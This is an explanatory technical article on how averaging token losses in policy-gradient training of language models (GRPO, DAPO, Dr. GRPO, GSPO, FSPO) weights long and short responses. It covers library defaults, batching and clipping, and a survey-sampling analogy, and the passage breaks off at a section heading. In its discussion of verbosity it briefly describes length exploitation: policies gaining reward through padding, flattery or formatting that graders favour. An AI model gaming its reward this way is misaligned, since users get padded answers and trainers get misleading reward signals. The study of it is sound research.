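# How averaging token losses weights long and short responses in policy-gradient training, and what it has to do with verbosity

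## Background: one reward, many token losses

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes answers to prompts, a grader gives each answer a score, and an optimiser adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use it to make chat models helpful and to make reasoning models better at mathematics and programming. Most of the methods in use are policy-gradient methods. In these, the grader gives one score per answer, but the loss has one term for every token (a word or a piece of a word), so developers have to choose how to average those terms. That choice determines how much a long answer affects the model compared with a short one. Some researchers blame it for models that write more than they need to, while others blame graders that give long answers higher scores.

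### From one reward to a sum over tokens

The model writes a response one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the response so far, and the sampler draws one and appends it. Generation stops when the model emits an end marker or reaches its token limit (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). The response's length, $L$, is its number of tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes its parameters.

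The response then receives a reward, $R$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources for it: a reward model that has learned to predict which of two responses people prefer, another language model acting as judge, and a program that checks the response. A reward from such a program is called a verifiable reward. Liu and colleagues used about the simplest possible verifiable reward, which is 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 if it doesn't.

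Training aims to maximise the average reward over responses that the model itself writes, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(y)]$. (The prompt is left out of the notation.) Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the gradient has to take a form that sampling can estimate. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give the standard route, which rests on the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

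$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The last expression is an average over the model's own responses, so we can estimate the gradient by sampling responses, multiplying each one's reward by $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$, and taking the mean.

The quantity $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is the score of the response: the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. Because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and so is the score:

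$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

A positive reward raises the log-probability of every token in the response, given the tokens before it. Because the only reward comes at the end and doesn't distinguish between tokens, a mistake on line three of a correct solution gets the same credit as the step that corrected it.

$L$ appears in this formula only as the upper limit of the sum. Nothing divides by it.

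### Why subtracting a baseline is harmless

With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong responses contribute nothing to the formula above and every correct response is made more likely, which makes the gradient estimate noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, a guess at the prompt's typical reward, and use the advantage $A=R-b$ in place of the reward. The policy gradient is then the expectation of the advantage times the score of the whole response.

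It is not obvious that this is allowed. It is, because the score averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

Probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so there is no direction that makes all responses more likely at once.

Suppose a model can give only two responses, a correct one with probability 0.25 and a wrong one with probability 0.75, and a single parameter (the log-odds of the correct one) controls the choice. The scores are then 0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for the wrong one, and their average is 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0. Without a baseline, the expected gradient is 0.25 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.1875, all of it from the correct response. With a baseline of 0.25, the correct response contributes 0.1406 and the wrong one 0.0469, which again add up to 0.1875, but the variance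 of a single sample drops from 0.105 to 0.047. The baseline terms cancel only if $b$ multiplies both scores equally. If the two responses are 100 and 10,000 tokens long, dividing each score by its response's length breaks the cancellation.

The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the response it applies to. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the leave-one-out version, which samples $G$ responses to a prompt and compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the other $G-1$. If the mean also includes the response's own reward, the expected gradient shrinks to $(G-1)/G$ of its true value but keeps its direction. With eight responses the factor is seven eighths, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for it.

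### PPO and GRPO

Sampling long responses is expensive, so developers often take several optimiser steps on one batch. After the first step the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, handles this with a probability ratio $\rho_t$, the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. PPO maximises, for each token,

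$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. If the advantage is positive and the token has already become more than 1.2 times as likely, the expression is flat and its gradient is zero. The same happens if the advantage is negative and the ratio has fallen below 0.8. In every other case the ordinary update goes through, including when the token has moved the wrong way. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with results scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. Clipping is weaker than it sounds, though. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that it removes the incentive to move further and puts no bound on the ratio itself. All tokens share the same parameters, so an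 update for one token can still carry another past the limit.

PPO computes advantages using a value model, a second network that learns to predict, from each partial response, the reward still to come. This gives each token its own advantage but requires a second network about the same size as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) argues that it is also hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. It replaces the value model with a baseline computed from the group of sampled responses, a method it calls group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

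One step of GRPO goes like this. The model samples, say, eight responses to one mathematics problem, and the checker marks two of them correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct response an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. The algorithm then forms the probability ratio for each token, applies PPO's clipping, averages, and updates the model. (The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Liu and colleagues, like many who train with verifiable rewards, leave it out.)

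Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much weight each prompt gets. If one response in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65, but if four are correct, each gets only +1. Liu and colleagues object that this gives extra weight to prompts that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replies in effect that the nearly-always-failed prompts may be the ones most worth learning from. This dispute is about weights between prompts and has little to do with length.

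Clipping can often be ignored too when studying the effect of length. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch of samples. On the first update the two models are identical, so every ratio equals 1 and nothing is clipped. The gradient of each token's term is then the advantage times the token's score, which is the plain policy gradient apart from the effect of averaging.

### Where length enters

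The code now holds a table with one row per response and one loss per token (the objective with its sign flipped), but the optimiser needs a single number. *DeepSeekMath* capped responses at 1,024 tokens, so its rows were fairly even in length. Lambert puts later reasoning models' answers to hard problems at 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens. A batch may well contain one response of 100 tokens and another of 10,000. The longer one supplies a hundred times as many loss terms, all with the same advantage.

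The code can combine token losses in three ways. The per-response mean, used in the original GRPO, averages the losses within each response and then across responses. The token mean sums the losses over all tokens and divides by the total number of tokens. The constant divisor divides that same sum by a number fixed in advance.

The PPO paper doesn't say how to average over responses of different lengths, because the problem doesn't arise in the version it spells out. There, each of $N$ parallel actors collects exactly $T$ steps, and the loss averages over all $NT$ of them. When every row has the same length, the three rules differ by a constant factor at most. Language model responses vary in length, and papers write the PPO objective for them in two ways. *DeepSeekMath* divides by response length, while Liu and colleagues use a plain sum. Liu and colleagues also inspected five open-source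 PPO implementations for language models and found that all five divided by response length. They guess, plausibly, that the habit came from pretraining, where developers pack text into rows of equal length and taking the mean of a row is harmless. Lambert likewise traces the division to common coding practice rather than to any derivation.

### Three things called "bias"

Much of the quarrel about these rules is hard to follow because the word "bias" does at least three jobs.

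In statistics, an estimator is biased if its expected value differs from the quantity it is meant to estimate. Gong and colleagues use the word this way when they call the gradient biased because each response's baseline includes that response's own reward. The term covers both trivial biases, like this one, and biases that point the update in a wrong direction. A claim of bias is meaningful only if it specifies the quantity being estimated.

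Others call a rule biased if it gives some responses more weight than others. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) finds a "sign-length coupling bias" in the token mean, where the balance between correct and wrong responses shifts with their average lengths. It also finds a "sequence equal-weighting bias" in the per-response mean, which gives each response the same weight however many tokens it has. Because the paper applies "bias" to both unequal and equal weights, the word describes the weighting rather than criticizing it.

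The third sense is a preference for long text as such, either in whoever assigns the reward or in the model that learns from it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested AI judges for this preference, using some comparisons in which the longer answer was only padded and others in which it was more complete. A Llama judge favoured the padding (+0.44 on the paper's scale) and a Claude judge slightly disfavoured it (−0.12), though both usually recognised the complete answer. Reward models can favour either verbose or concise answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a reward model built on DeBERTa, a small older language model, picked the correct solution to grade-school mathematics problems 83.7% of the time when that solution was the verbose one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. A Llama-based reward model from AllenAI picked it 56.2% and 81.2% of the time, respectively.

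Papers use "length bias" to mean different things, and confusing them has practical consequences. Liu and colleagues define "response-level length bias" as the result of dividing each response's loss by its own length, and they proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") that removes the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, uses "length bias" for the greater influence of long responses under the token mean. It says Dr. GRPO was built to remove this bias and recommends the per-response mean as the fix, but that mean applies the same division Liu and colleagues wanted to remove. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) uses "length bias" for the measured gap in length between a model's correct and incorrect responses.

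The senses are also independent. If the reward model scores long text higher, an estimator with no statistical bias will still train the policy to write long text, because its estimate of that reward's gradient is correct on average.

### Verbosity and length exploitation

Verbosity here means length that adds nothing to the correctness or usefulness of a response. By this definition, a forty-word reply to a yes-or-no question may be more verbose than an 8,000-token proof that needs every token. A rise in average length during training is therefore not evidence of verbosity until someone shows that the extra tokens were unnecessary.

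Length exploitation, more narrowly, means that a policy gains reward by writing more because the reward model or judge favours length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that reward models can learn to score longer responses higher even when the extra text doesn't help anyone. Wang and colleagues group length with other surface traits, such as flattery and formatting, that a policy can produce more easily than better reasoning.

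A 0-or-1 checker gives a correct answer a reward of 1 whether it took 200 tokens or 20,000. Padding therefore doesn't raise the reward, though longer working may make a correct answer more likely. If a model trained on such a reward still becomes verbose, the cause must be something other than a grader's bias toward length, and the averaging rule is one possibility.

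## Working out the weight each response receives

All three averaging rules produce a gradient of the same form. With one update per batch, so that every probability ratio equals 1, a batch of $G$ responses gives

$$\hat g=\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i\,A_i\,S_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, and $S_i$ is its score, summed over its $L_i$ tokens. The averaging rule affects only the weight $w_i$. You can find $w_i$ by following one token's loss through the code and noting every number that divides it.

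The per-response mean divides by $L_i$ and then by $G$, the number of responses. The constant divisor is listed in the table as $GM$, where $M$ is a fixed number. Each token in a response has weight $w_i$, so the whole response has weight $L_i w_i$. Dividing that by the batch total gives the response's share.

| Averaging rule | Weight on each token, $w_i$ | Share of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response mean | $1/(G L_i)$ | $1/G$ |
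| Token mean | $1/\sum_j L_j$ | $L_i/\sum_j L_j$ |
| Constant divisor | $1/(G M)$ | $L_i/\sum_j L_j$ |

A response's share of the weight can differ from its share of the gradient. The token scores within a response point in different directions and partly cancel, so a response with half the weight may contribute much less than half of the update. The weights are still the right quantity to compare, because they are all that the averaging rule controls.

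### Where the three rules came from

*DeepSeekMath* introduced the per-response mean as part of GRPO in 2024. The other two, both reactions to it, appeared within four days of each other in March 2025.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a system for training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. It argues that the per-response mean gives little weight to each token in a long response, so the model learns slowly from the reasoning in good long solutions. For the same reason, training failed to discourage the gibberish and repeated words that often appeared in the longest responses. *DAPO* therefore switched to the token mean.

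Liu and colleagues instead started from their version of the PPO objective, which is a plain sum over tokens. They therefore divided the summed token losses by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate, rather than by the response's length. They add that other constants also work and change only the size of the gradient.

Although the arguments for them differ, the token mean and the constant divisor give the same relative weights within a batch when the token mean is taken over the whole batch. The constant-divisor gradient is then the token-mean gradient multiplied by the batch's average length and divided by $M$. Across batches, the token mean lowers the weight of every token when responses get longer, while the constant divisor keeps it the same. The value of $M$ matters little with Adam, the usual optimiser, because Adam normalises its steps by the recent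 size of the gradient.

### Four responses worked through

Suppose a model writes four responses to one problem. The two correct responses are 100 and 300 tokens long, and the two wrong ones are 600 and 1,000. With rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the mean reward is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it would double all four advantages and change nothing below. Let $M$ be 1,000. Token weights are in ten-thousandths.

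| Response | Per-response mean: token weight | Share | Token mean: token weight | Share | Constant divisor: token weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, correct | 25 | 25% | 5 | 5% | 2.5 | 5% |
| 300 tokens, correct | 8.3 | 25% | 5 | 15% | 2.5 | 15% |
| 600 tokens, wrong | 4.2 | 25% | 5 | 30% | 2.5 | 30% |
| 1,000 tokens, wrong | 2.5 | 25% | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 50% |

Under the per-response mean, a token in the shortest response counts ten times as much as a token in the longest. Under the other two rules, all tokens count equally, so the longest response counts ten times as much as the shortest.

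The choice of mean also changes the balance between correct and wrong responses. Under the per-response mean, the two correct responses and the two wrong ones each receive half the weight in total. Under the token mean, the wrong pair receives 80% because its responses are longer, so the terms that make tokens less likely outweigh those that make tokens more likely by four to one. If the correct responses had been the long ones, they would have received the 80%.

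### Reading the rule off a trainer

An algorithm's name does not reliably indicate its averaging rule. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tabulates nine methods for training agents. The formula in the row labelled GRPO divides by the total number of tokens, and the original GRPO formula appears in the next row as a variant. DAPO's system runs on the open-source library verl. According to verl's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the GRPO paper, *DeepSeekMath*, used the per-response mean, but every GRPO example script in the library uses the token mean. Someone who runs one of these scripts and reports a result "for GRPO" has therefore tested a different rule from the one in the paper.

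The option name "Dr. GRPO" is no safer a guide to the weighting. Zeng (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization Done Right (Dr.GRPO)*, documents the option for another library, AReaL, and lists two parameters that differ from GRPO. Both concern how the trainer normalises advantages. It still subtracts the group's mean reward but no longer divides by the standard deviation. The list doesn't include a length divisor, though removing that divisor is the half of Dr. GRPO that matters here.

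You can confirm the weighting by finding the line of code that reduces the table of token losses to one number and checking its denominator. The table comes with a mask, which has a 1 for each real token and a 0 for padding. If the code sums the mask along each row and divides that row's loss by the result, it computes a per-response mean. If it sums the mask over all rows and divides the total loss by that, it computes a token mean. If the denominator doesn't use the mask, it is a constant. The advantages also need checking, because a trainer can divide them by length before passing them to the loss function.

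You can also test the function without relying on a correct reading of the code. Give it the four responses above, with each token loss as a free variable, and the derivatives of its output with respect to those losses are the token weights. Weights ranging from 0.0025 down to 0.00025 indicate a per-response mean, while a weight of 0.0005 for every token indicates a token mean.

Liu and colleagues inspected five PPO implementations (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found that all of them divided by response length. The last two belong to projects that had reported responses growing longer during training. Both projects said they used PPO, so anyone who assumed their code followed the PPO formula would have ruled out the averaging rule as a cause of the longer responses.

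That was March 2025, and the defaults have moved since. TRL is Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, and its options appear in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. Those for verl come from the source code of verl. As of mid-2026 they were:

| | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the setting | `loss_type` | `loss_agg_mode` |
| Per-response mean | `grpo` | `seq-mean-token-mean` |
| Token mean, whole batch | `dapo` (default) | `token-mean` (default) |
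| Constant divisor | `dr_grpo` | `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` |

verl has a fourth mode, `seq-mean-token-sum`, which sums the losses in each response and averages over responses. That is a constant divisor with $M=1$. In a third library, SWIFT, the `grpo` loss type is also the per-response mean, as SWIFT's *Loss Types* sets out. OpenRLHF divided by response length at the time of the audit. The library slime averages the tokens of each complete attempt at a task and then averages over attempts, which is the per-response mean whenever an attempt consists of one response.

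With both constants in the table, token weights can change unintentionally. In TRL the divisor is the maximum completion length, which defaults to 256 tokens. Raising that maximum from 4,096 to 16,384 to give the model more room on hard problems also divides every token's weight by four. In verl the user is supposed to set the constant; otherwise the code uses the width of the padded table. If that width follows the longest response in the batch, a token in a batch whose longest response has 1,000 tokens gets four times the weight it would get in a batch whose longest has 4,000. A comment in verl's code advises setting the value by hand for this reason.

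Hugging Face advises against the `grpo` option because of its "length bias". On the same page, it describes the token mean in the parameter list as a method introduced to eliminate length bias, but says in the discussion of loss types that the method reduces the bias without eliminating it completely. Both descriptions can be true if "bias" has a different sense in each. The token mean gives every token the same weight, but its divisor still depends on the lengths of the responses the model produced.

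### Averages of averages

A batch rarely fits into the memory of one processor, so the trainer splits it into pieces (micro-batches), sometimes across several devices. It computes a loss and gradient for each piece and combines them before updating the model. Splitting doesn't change the weights if the trainer divides each piece's summed token losses by the same number, computed from the whole batch. But if it divides the sum for each of $K$ pieces by that piece's own token count, $T_k$, and averages the results, a token in piece $k$ has weight $1/(K T_k)$. A response's share of the total weight then depends on which other responses are in the same piece.

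Here are the shares of the four responses under a token mean that the trainer takes piece by piece:

| How the trainer cuts the batch | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 600 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 with 1,000; 300 with 600 | 4.5% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 45.5% |
| 100 with 300; 600 with 1,000 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Four pieces | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

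In the third row, the 300-token response carries more weight than the 1,000-token one. The last row is the per-response mean, because the token count of a piece with one response is that response's length. So a trainer can be described as using a token mean, and contain a line that computes one, but still apply a per-response mean because the batch size per device is 1.

TRL offers this piecewise version as `bnpo`. Hugging Face notes that it equals the GRPO loss at a per-device batch size of 1, and that otherwise results may "slightly vary" with the local batch size. The variation is slight if each piece holds dozens of responses, because the pieces will then have similar total token counts. With long responses, memory may allow only one or two per piece, and the shares can then change as much as they do in the table.

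The same mistake has also occurred outside reinforcement learning. In *Bugs in LLM Training*, Daniel and Michael (2024), who run the training software company Unsloth, reported what they called a universal issue in gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several pieces of a batch before each update. Accumulation should give the same result as processing the full batch at once, but it didn't when responses had unequal lengths. They pointed out that training on several devices has the same problem.

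The fix is to count the tokens in all the pieces first, sum the losses without averaging, and divide by that count. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes this for its general-purpose trainer, which passes the count to the loss function as `num_items_in_batch`. If a custom loss function doesn't accept this argument, the trainer divides by the number of accumulation steps instead, which again gives an average of averages.

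Distributed training usually averages gradients across devices, but this calculation needs their sum. verl therefore has each device divide its summed loss by the token count of the whole batch and multiply by the number of devices. If one of two devices holds the 400 tokens of the correct responses and the other holds the 1,600 tokens of the wrong ones, both divide by 2,000, the averaging halves both contributions, and the factor of 2 restores them. The function that does this stops with an error if there is more than one device and it hasn't been given the global token count.

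The per-response mean still weights responses equally after this kind of splitting, as long as every piece holds the same number of responses. Some trainers instead fill each piece up to a token budget, which can make the weights unequal. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the three shorter responses fit into one piece and the longest goes in another. Averaging the two pieces' per-response means then gives the longest response 50% of the weight and the others 16.7% each, instead of the intended 25% for every response.

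Grouping responses by prompt can produce the same effect intentionally. The formula in *DAPO* divides by the number of tokens in one prompt's group of responses and then averages over prompts. Each response is weighted by its length within its group, as in an ordinary token mean, but every prompt gets equal weight. Suppose a batch has two prompts, an easy problem whose responses total 2,000 tokens and a hard one whose responses total 8,000. Each problem gets half the weight, so a token on the easy problem counts four times as much as one on the hard problem. verl's `token-mean` divides by the tokens of the whole batch instead, which gives the hard problem 80% of the weight. Both are token means, so the phrase "token-level loss" alone doesn't show which one a paper used.

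### Agents: what counts as one response?

When an agent attempts a task, the model repeatedly receives a prompt, calls a tool, and receives the result. A program called the harness runs the tools and composes each prompt. The formulas above assume one row in the loss table per response, but it isn't obvious what a row should be when an attempt includes several prompts and outputs.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes training through an existing harness, where the trainer receives only a list of prompts and the model's replies. To avoid processing the same text repeatedly, the trainer joins two consecutive calls into one row if the second prompt begins with exactly the tokens of the first prompt and its reply. Often it can't, because the harness may have summarised the earlier conversation or handed part of the job to a second agent. Unchanged text can also be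 tokenised differently. For example, the model may write "having" as "h" and "aving", but when the harness passes the word on, the tokeniser splits it into "hav" and "ing". Each mismatch starts a new row. In the paper's training of a coding agent, only 36% of attempts stayed in one row, and the average attempt produced 2.41 rows.

They give an example with three attempts. A splits into rows of 50 and 100 tokens, B into three rows of 30 tokens each, and C stays in one row of 40. Their three ways of normalising the loss lead to these shares:

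| Normalisation | A (150 tokens) | B (90 tokens) | C (40 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token mean | 53.6% | 32.1% | 14.3% |
| Mean per row, then over rows | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7% |
| Mean per attempt, then over attempts | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In the middle line, B gets half the weight only because it broke into more pieces. If the tokeniser caused the breaks, that weight is unintended and unrelated to how well the agent did. He et al. reject this option for that reason and favour the last one, which is also how slime normalises.

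Splitting an attempt into several rows can also distort the baseline. Suppose a successful attempt with reward 1 is split into three rows, and a failed attempt with reward 0 stays in one row. Averaging the reward over attempts gives a baseline of 0.5 and advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. Averaging over rows gives a baseline of 0.75, so each successful row gets +0.25 and the failed row gets −0.75. According to He and colleagues, slime and AReaL average over rows, while Polar and verl's agent extension average over attempts.

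Some trainers split every attempt into several samples by design. In *ARLArena*, Wang and colleagues divide each agent session into single turns and treat each turn as a sample. A per-response mean over those samples therefore gives every turn equal weight. A session of twelve turns and a session of five contribute seventeen samples, so the twelve-turn session gets 12/17, or about 71%, of their combined weight, however many tokens either contains.

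AsyncWebRL, a trainer for agents that browse the web, starts from a loss that sums the token losses within each step and then divides by the number of steps in the session (*Algorithm Design*). Failed sessions in its environment average 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1, so a token in a typical failure carries about 40% of the weight of a token in a typical success. AsyncWebRL applies Dr. GRPO's remedy to steps, dividing by a constant 10 instead. For a success of 5 steps and a failure of 12, with 200 tokens in each step, this changes their shares of the total weight from 50% each to 29% for the success and 71% for the failure.

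AsyncWebRL says the original division gives every session the same total weight, but this is true only when steps are equally long. The formula averages over steps but sums the tokens within each step, so a session with 400-token steps gets twice the weight of one with 200-token steps.

The code also shows why it is useful to check the advantages as well as the loss function. It divides the advantage, rather than the loss, by either the session's own step count (the default) or 10, and the loss function later takes a plain token mean over the batch. Dividing by 10 gives an ordinary token mean at a tenth of the size. Dividing by the step count does not, so somebody who read only the loss function would wrongly conclude that the default was a token mean.

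### Ratios and clips that cover a whole response

The algebra so far assumed that every probability ratio equals 1. When a trainer makes several updates per batch, the ratios drift, and some methods compute one ratio for the whole response in place of one per token. The reasoning is that a reward for the whole response calls for a ratio on the same scale. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

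$$s_i=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t})}\Big),\qquad \nabla s_i=\frac{s_i}{L_i}\,S_i$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the responses. The gradient on the right contains a division by length that appears nowhere in the averaging code. Average $s_iA_i$ over the $G$ responses and the weight on each score is $s_i/(G L_i)$, which is the per-response mean with a small correction. Take a token mean instead and each response contributes $L_i$ identical copies of $s_iA_i$. The lengths cancel, and the weight is $s_i/\sum_j L_j$.

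Both versions are in circulation. The GSPO row in the table by Wang and colleagues has the token mean. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends the `grpo` loss type for reproducing the GSPO paper. At the start of an update, the four responses would get 5, 15, 30 and 50% under the first and 25% each under the second. Hugging Face also notes that the sequence-level ratio makes no difference as long as the model hasn't moved since it wrote the responses, which is what the algebra predicts. (A further TRL option, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length and so undoes the division.)

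Clipping now applies to whole responses. If $s_i$ leaves the permitted range in the direction that the advantage favours, the entire response drops out of the gradient. The recommended range extends only 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, whereas PPO allows 0.2 per token. An average over hundreds of tokens moves much less than a single token's ratio. How much less depends on the number of tokens, so length again affects whether a response is clipped.

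*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows how a response's length affects how often it is clipped. The log-ratio of a whole response is a sum of many small terms, so its spread should grow with the square root of the length $L$. It did in 217,454 responses from the paper's own training runs, where the standard deviation was about $0.0304\sqrt{L}$. GSPO divides the sum by $L$, so the spread shrinks as $1/\sqrt{L}$ and long responses fall within a fixed clipping range more often. Other methods clip the full product of the ratios without dividing. In the paper's example, a version of RLOO (named after the leave-one-out baseline), the spread grows with $\sqrt{L}$ and long responses fall within the range less often.

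Their own proposal, FSPO (fair sequence policy optimisation), clips the full log-ratio with a band that itself widens as $\sqrt{L}$. The probability of passing is then the same at every length. Putting the four lengths into their formulas, with the upper limits of 1.0004 for GSPO and 1.667 for RLOO and a band of $0.03\sqrt{L}$ for FSPO, gives these chances of surviving the clip:

| Length | GSPO | RLOO | FSPO |
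|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 10% | 91% | 68% |
| 300 tokens | 18% | 67% | 68% |
| 600 tokens | 25% | 51% | 68% |
| 1,000 tokens | 32% | 40% | 68% |

These survival rates are rough, and the real ones are higher, because the formulas count a response as clipped when its ratio moves too far in either direction, whereas PPO's rule drops it in only one. The trend matters more than the exact values. Multiplying the unclipped shares by the survival rates and rescaling them to total 100% changes GSPO's shares from 25% each to about 12, 21, 29 and 38%. RLOO, which doesn't divide by length, starts from 5, 15, 30 and 50%, and clipping changes these to roughly 9, 20, 30 and 40%. The two methods therefore give responses rather similar weights after clipping, despite their opposite averaging rules.

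To measure the distortion in real runs, Mao and colleagues divided the acceptance rate at each length by the average rate, then took half the mean absolute deviation of these ratios from 1. A value of 0 means the acceptance rate is the same at every length. Excluding responses under 1,000 tokens, they found 0.264 for GSPO, 0.162 for RLOO and 0.037 for FSPO. They also prove that, under some assumptions about how clipping behaves at each length, the clipped update points in nearly the same direction as the unclipped one when this value is small.

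The training results are encouraging for FSPO but less clear-cut. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the final checkpoints averaged 48.98 points on three mathematics tests with FSPO, 47.05 with GRPO, 46.83 with GSPO and 46.14 with RLOO. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, FSPO led RLOO by 29.16 to 28.39 at the end of training, but its best checkpoint scored slightly below RLOO's. FSPO differs from GSPO in two ways, because it drops the division by length and also changes the clip. The comparison with RLOO is cleaner because neither method divides by length, which leaves the clipping range as the main difference.

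RLOO's responses eventually became extremely long, and much of the added text was filler. Mao and colleagues suggest that long wrong answers went unpenalized because clipping removed them so often. To test whether FSPO does better simply because it clips long responses less, they gave RLOO a much wider fixed clipping range. This didn't help, and sometimes made results worse.

Masks have the same effect as clips but are easier to overlook. Trainers often mask responses that hit the token limit, because a truncated response can't be graded fairly. *DAPO* calls this overlong filtering, and TRL has an option for it that is off by default. If the limit in the running example were 1,000 tokens and the longest response had hit it, that response would have zero weight, and the other three would have token-mean shares of 10, 30 and 60%.

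Another mask in TRL is on by default whenever a separate program, vLLM, generates the responses. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and TRL discards any response for which the ratio between the two probabilities exceeds 3. If that ratio is the product over all tokens, small differences compound, and a steady difference of 0.1% per token passes the limit at 1,100 tokens. A trainer set to weight every token equally would then give no weight to some of its longest responses.

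## What each average estimates: lessons from survey sampling

Survey statisticians have long had to average over groups of unequal size. Suppose a town wants to know how often its residents take the bus. It has a list of addresses but no list of people, so it picks households at random and interviews everyone who lives there. Statisticians call this cluster sampling, where the clusters are the units sampled (households) and the elements are the units measured (people).

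Suppose half of the households consist of one person who takes ten trips a week, and the other half of four people who take four trips each. The average household makes 13 trips a week. The average resident makes 5.2, because one household of each kind adds up to 26 trips by five people. Calculating the trips per person in each household and then averaging over households gives 7. All three averages are correct, but multiplying 7 by the number of residents would overestimate the total number of trips by 35%.

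An estimand is the population quantity that a calculation is meant to estimate, and the calculation is the estimator. Here the estimands are the mean cluster total (13), the ratio of means (5.2) and the mean of ratios (7). The number of trips per resident is the ratio of means, 5.2. *Debiased machine learning for combining probability and nonprobability survey data* (Seaman, Nyberg and colleagues, 2025) defines a population mean the same way, as the total over all clusters divided by their total size.

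### Responses as clusters

A training batch is a cluster sample too. The model generates whole responses, so the responses are the clusters and the tokens are the elements. The length $L_i$ corresponds to the size of a household. The household's trips correspond to $Y_i=A_iS_i$, the advantage of the response times its score, which is a total over its tokens. $Y_i$ is a vector with one entry per model parameter, and the formulas below hold for each entry separately. As the number of responses grows, the averaging rules approach these quantities:

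| Averaging rule | Computed from the batch | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Constant divisor | $\sum_i Y_i/(GM)$ | $\mathbb{E}[Y]/M$ |
| Token mean | $\sum_i Y_i/\sum_i L_i$ | $\mathbb{E}[Y]/\mathbb{E}[L]$ |
| Per-response mean | $\frac1G\sum_i Y_i/L_i$ | $\mathbb{E}[Y/L]$ |

This correspondence is a deduction from the definitions, not a published theorem, but it needs nothing beyond the law of large numbers.

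$\mathbb{E}[Y]$ is the expected advantage times the score of the whole response, which is the policy gradient. The constant divisor therefore estimates the policy gradient up to the fixed factor $1/M$. (If each baseline includes the response's own reward, there is also the factor $(G-1)/G$.)

The token mean estimates the policy gradient divided by the average response length. Its direction is right, but its size falls as the model's responses get longer. This change is slow, and Adam largely undoes it.

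The per-response mean estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y/L]$, and no constant factor turns that into the policy gradient in general.

The training objective averages the reward over responses, so its gradient counts each response's score *total* once. In the bus survey, this corresponds to 13 trips per household, where a household of four counts with all its trips. Counting each response once therefore doesn't justify the per-response mean, which replaces each total with a per-token figure by dividing by length, a step the objective doesn't include.

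### What division by length does to the direction

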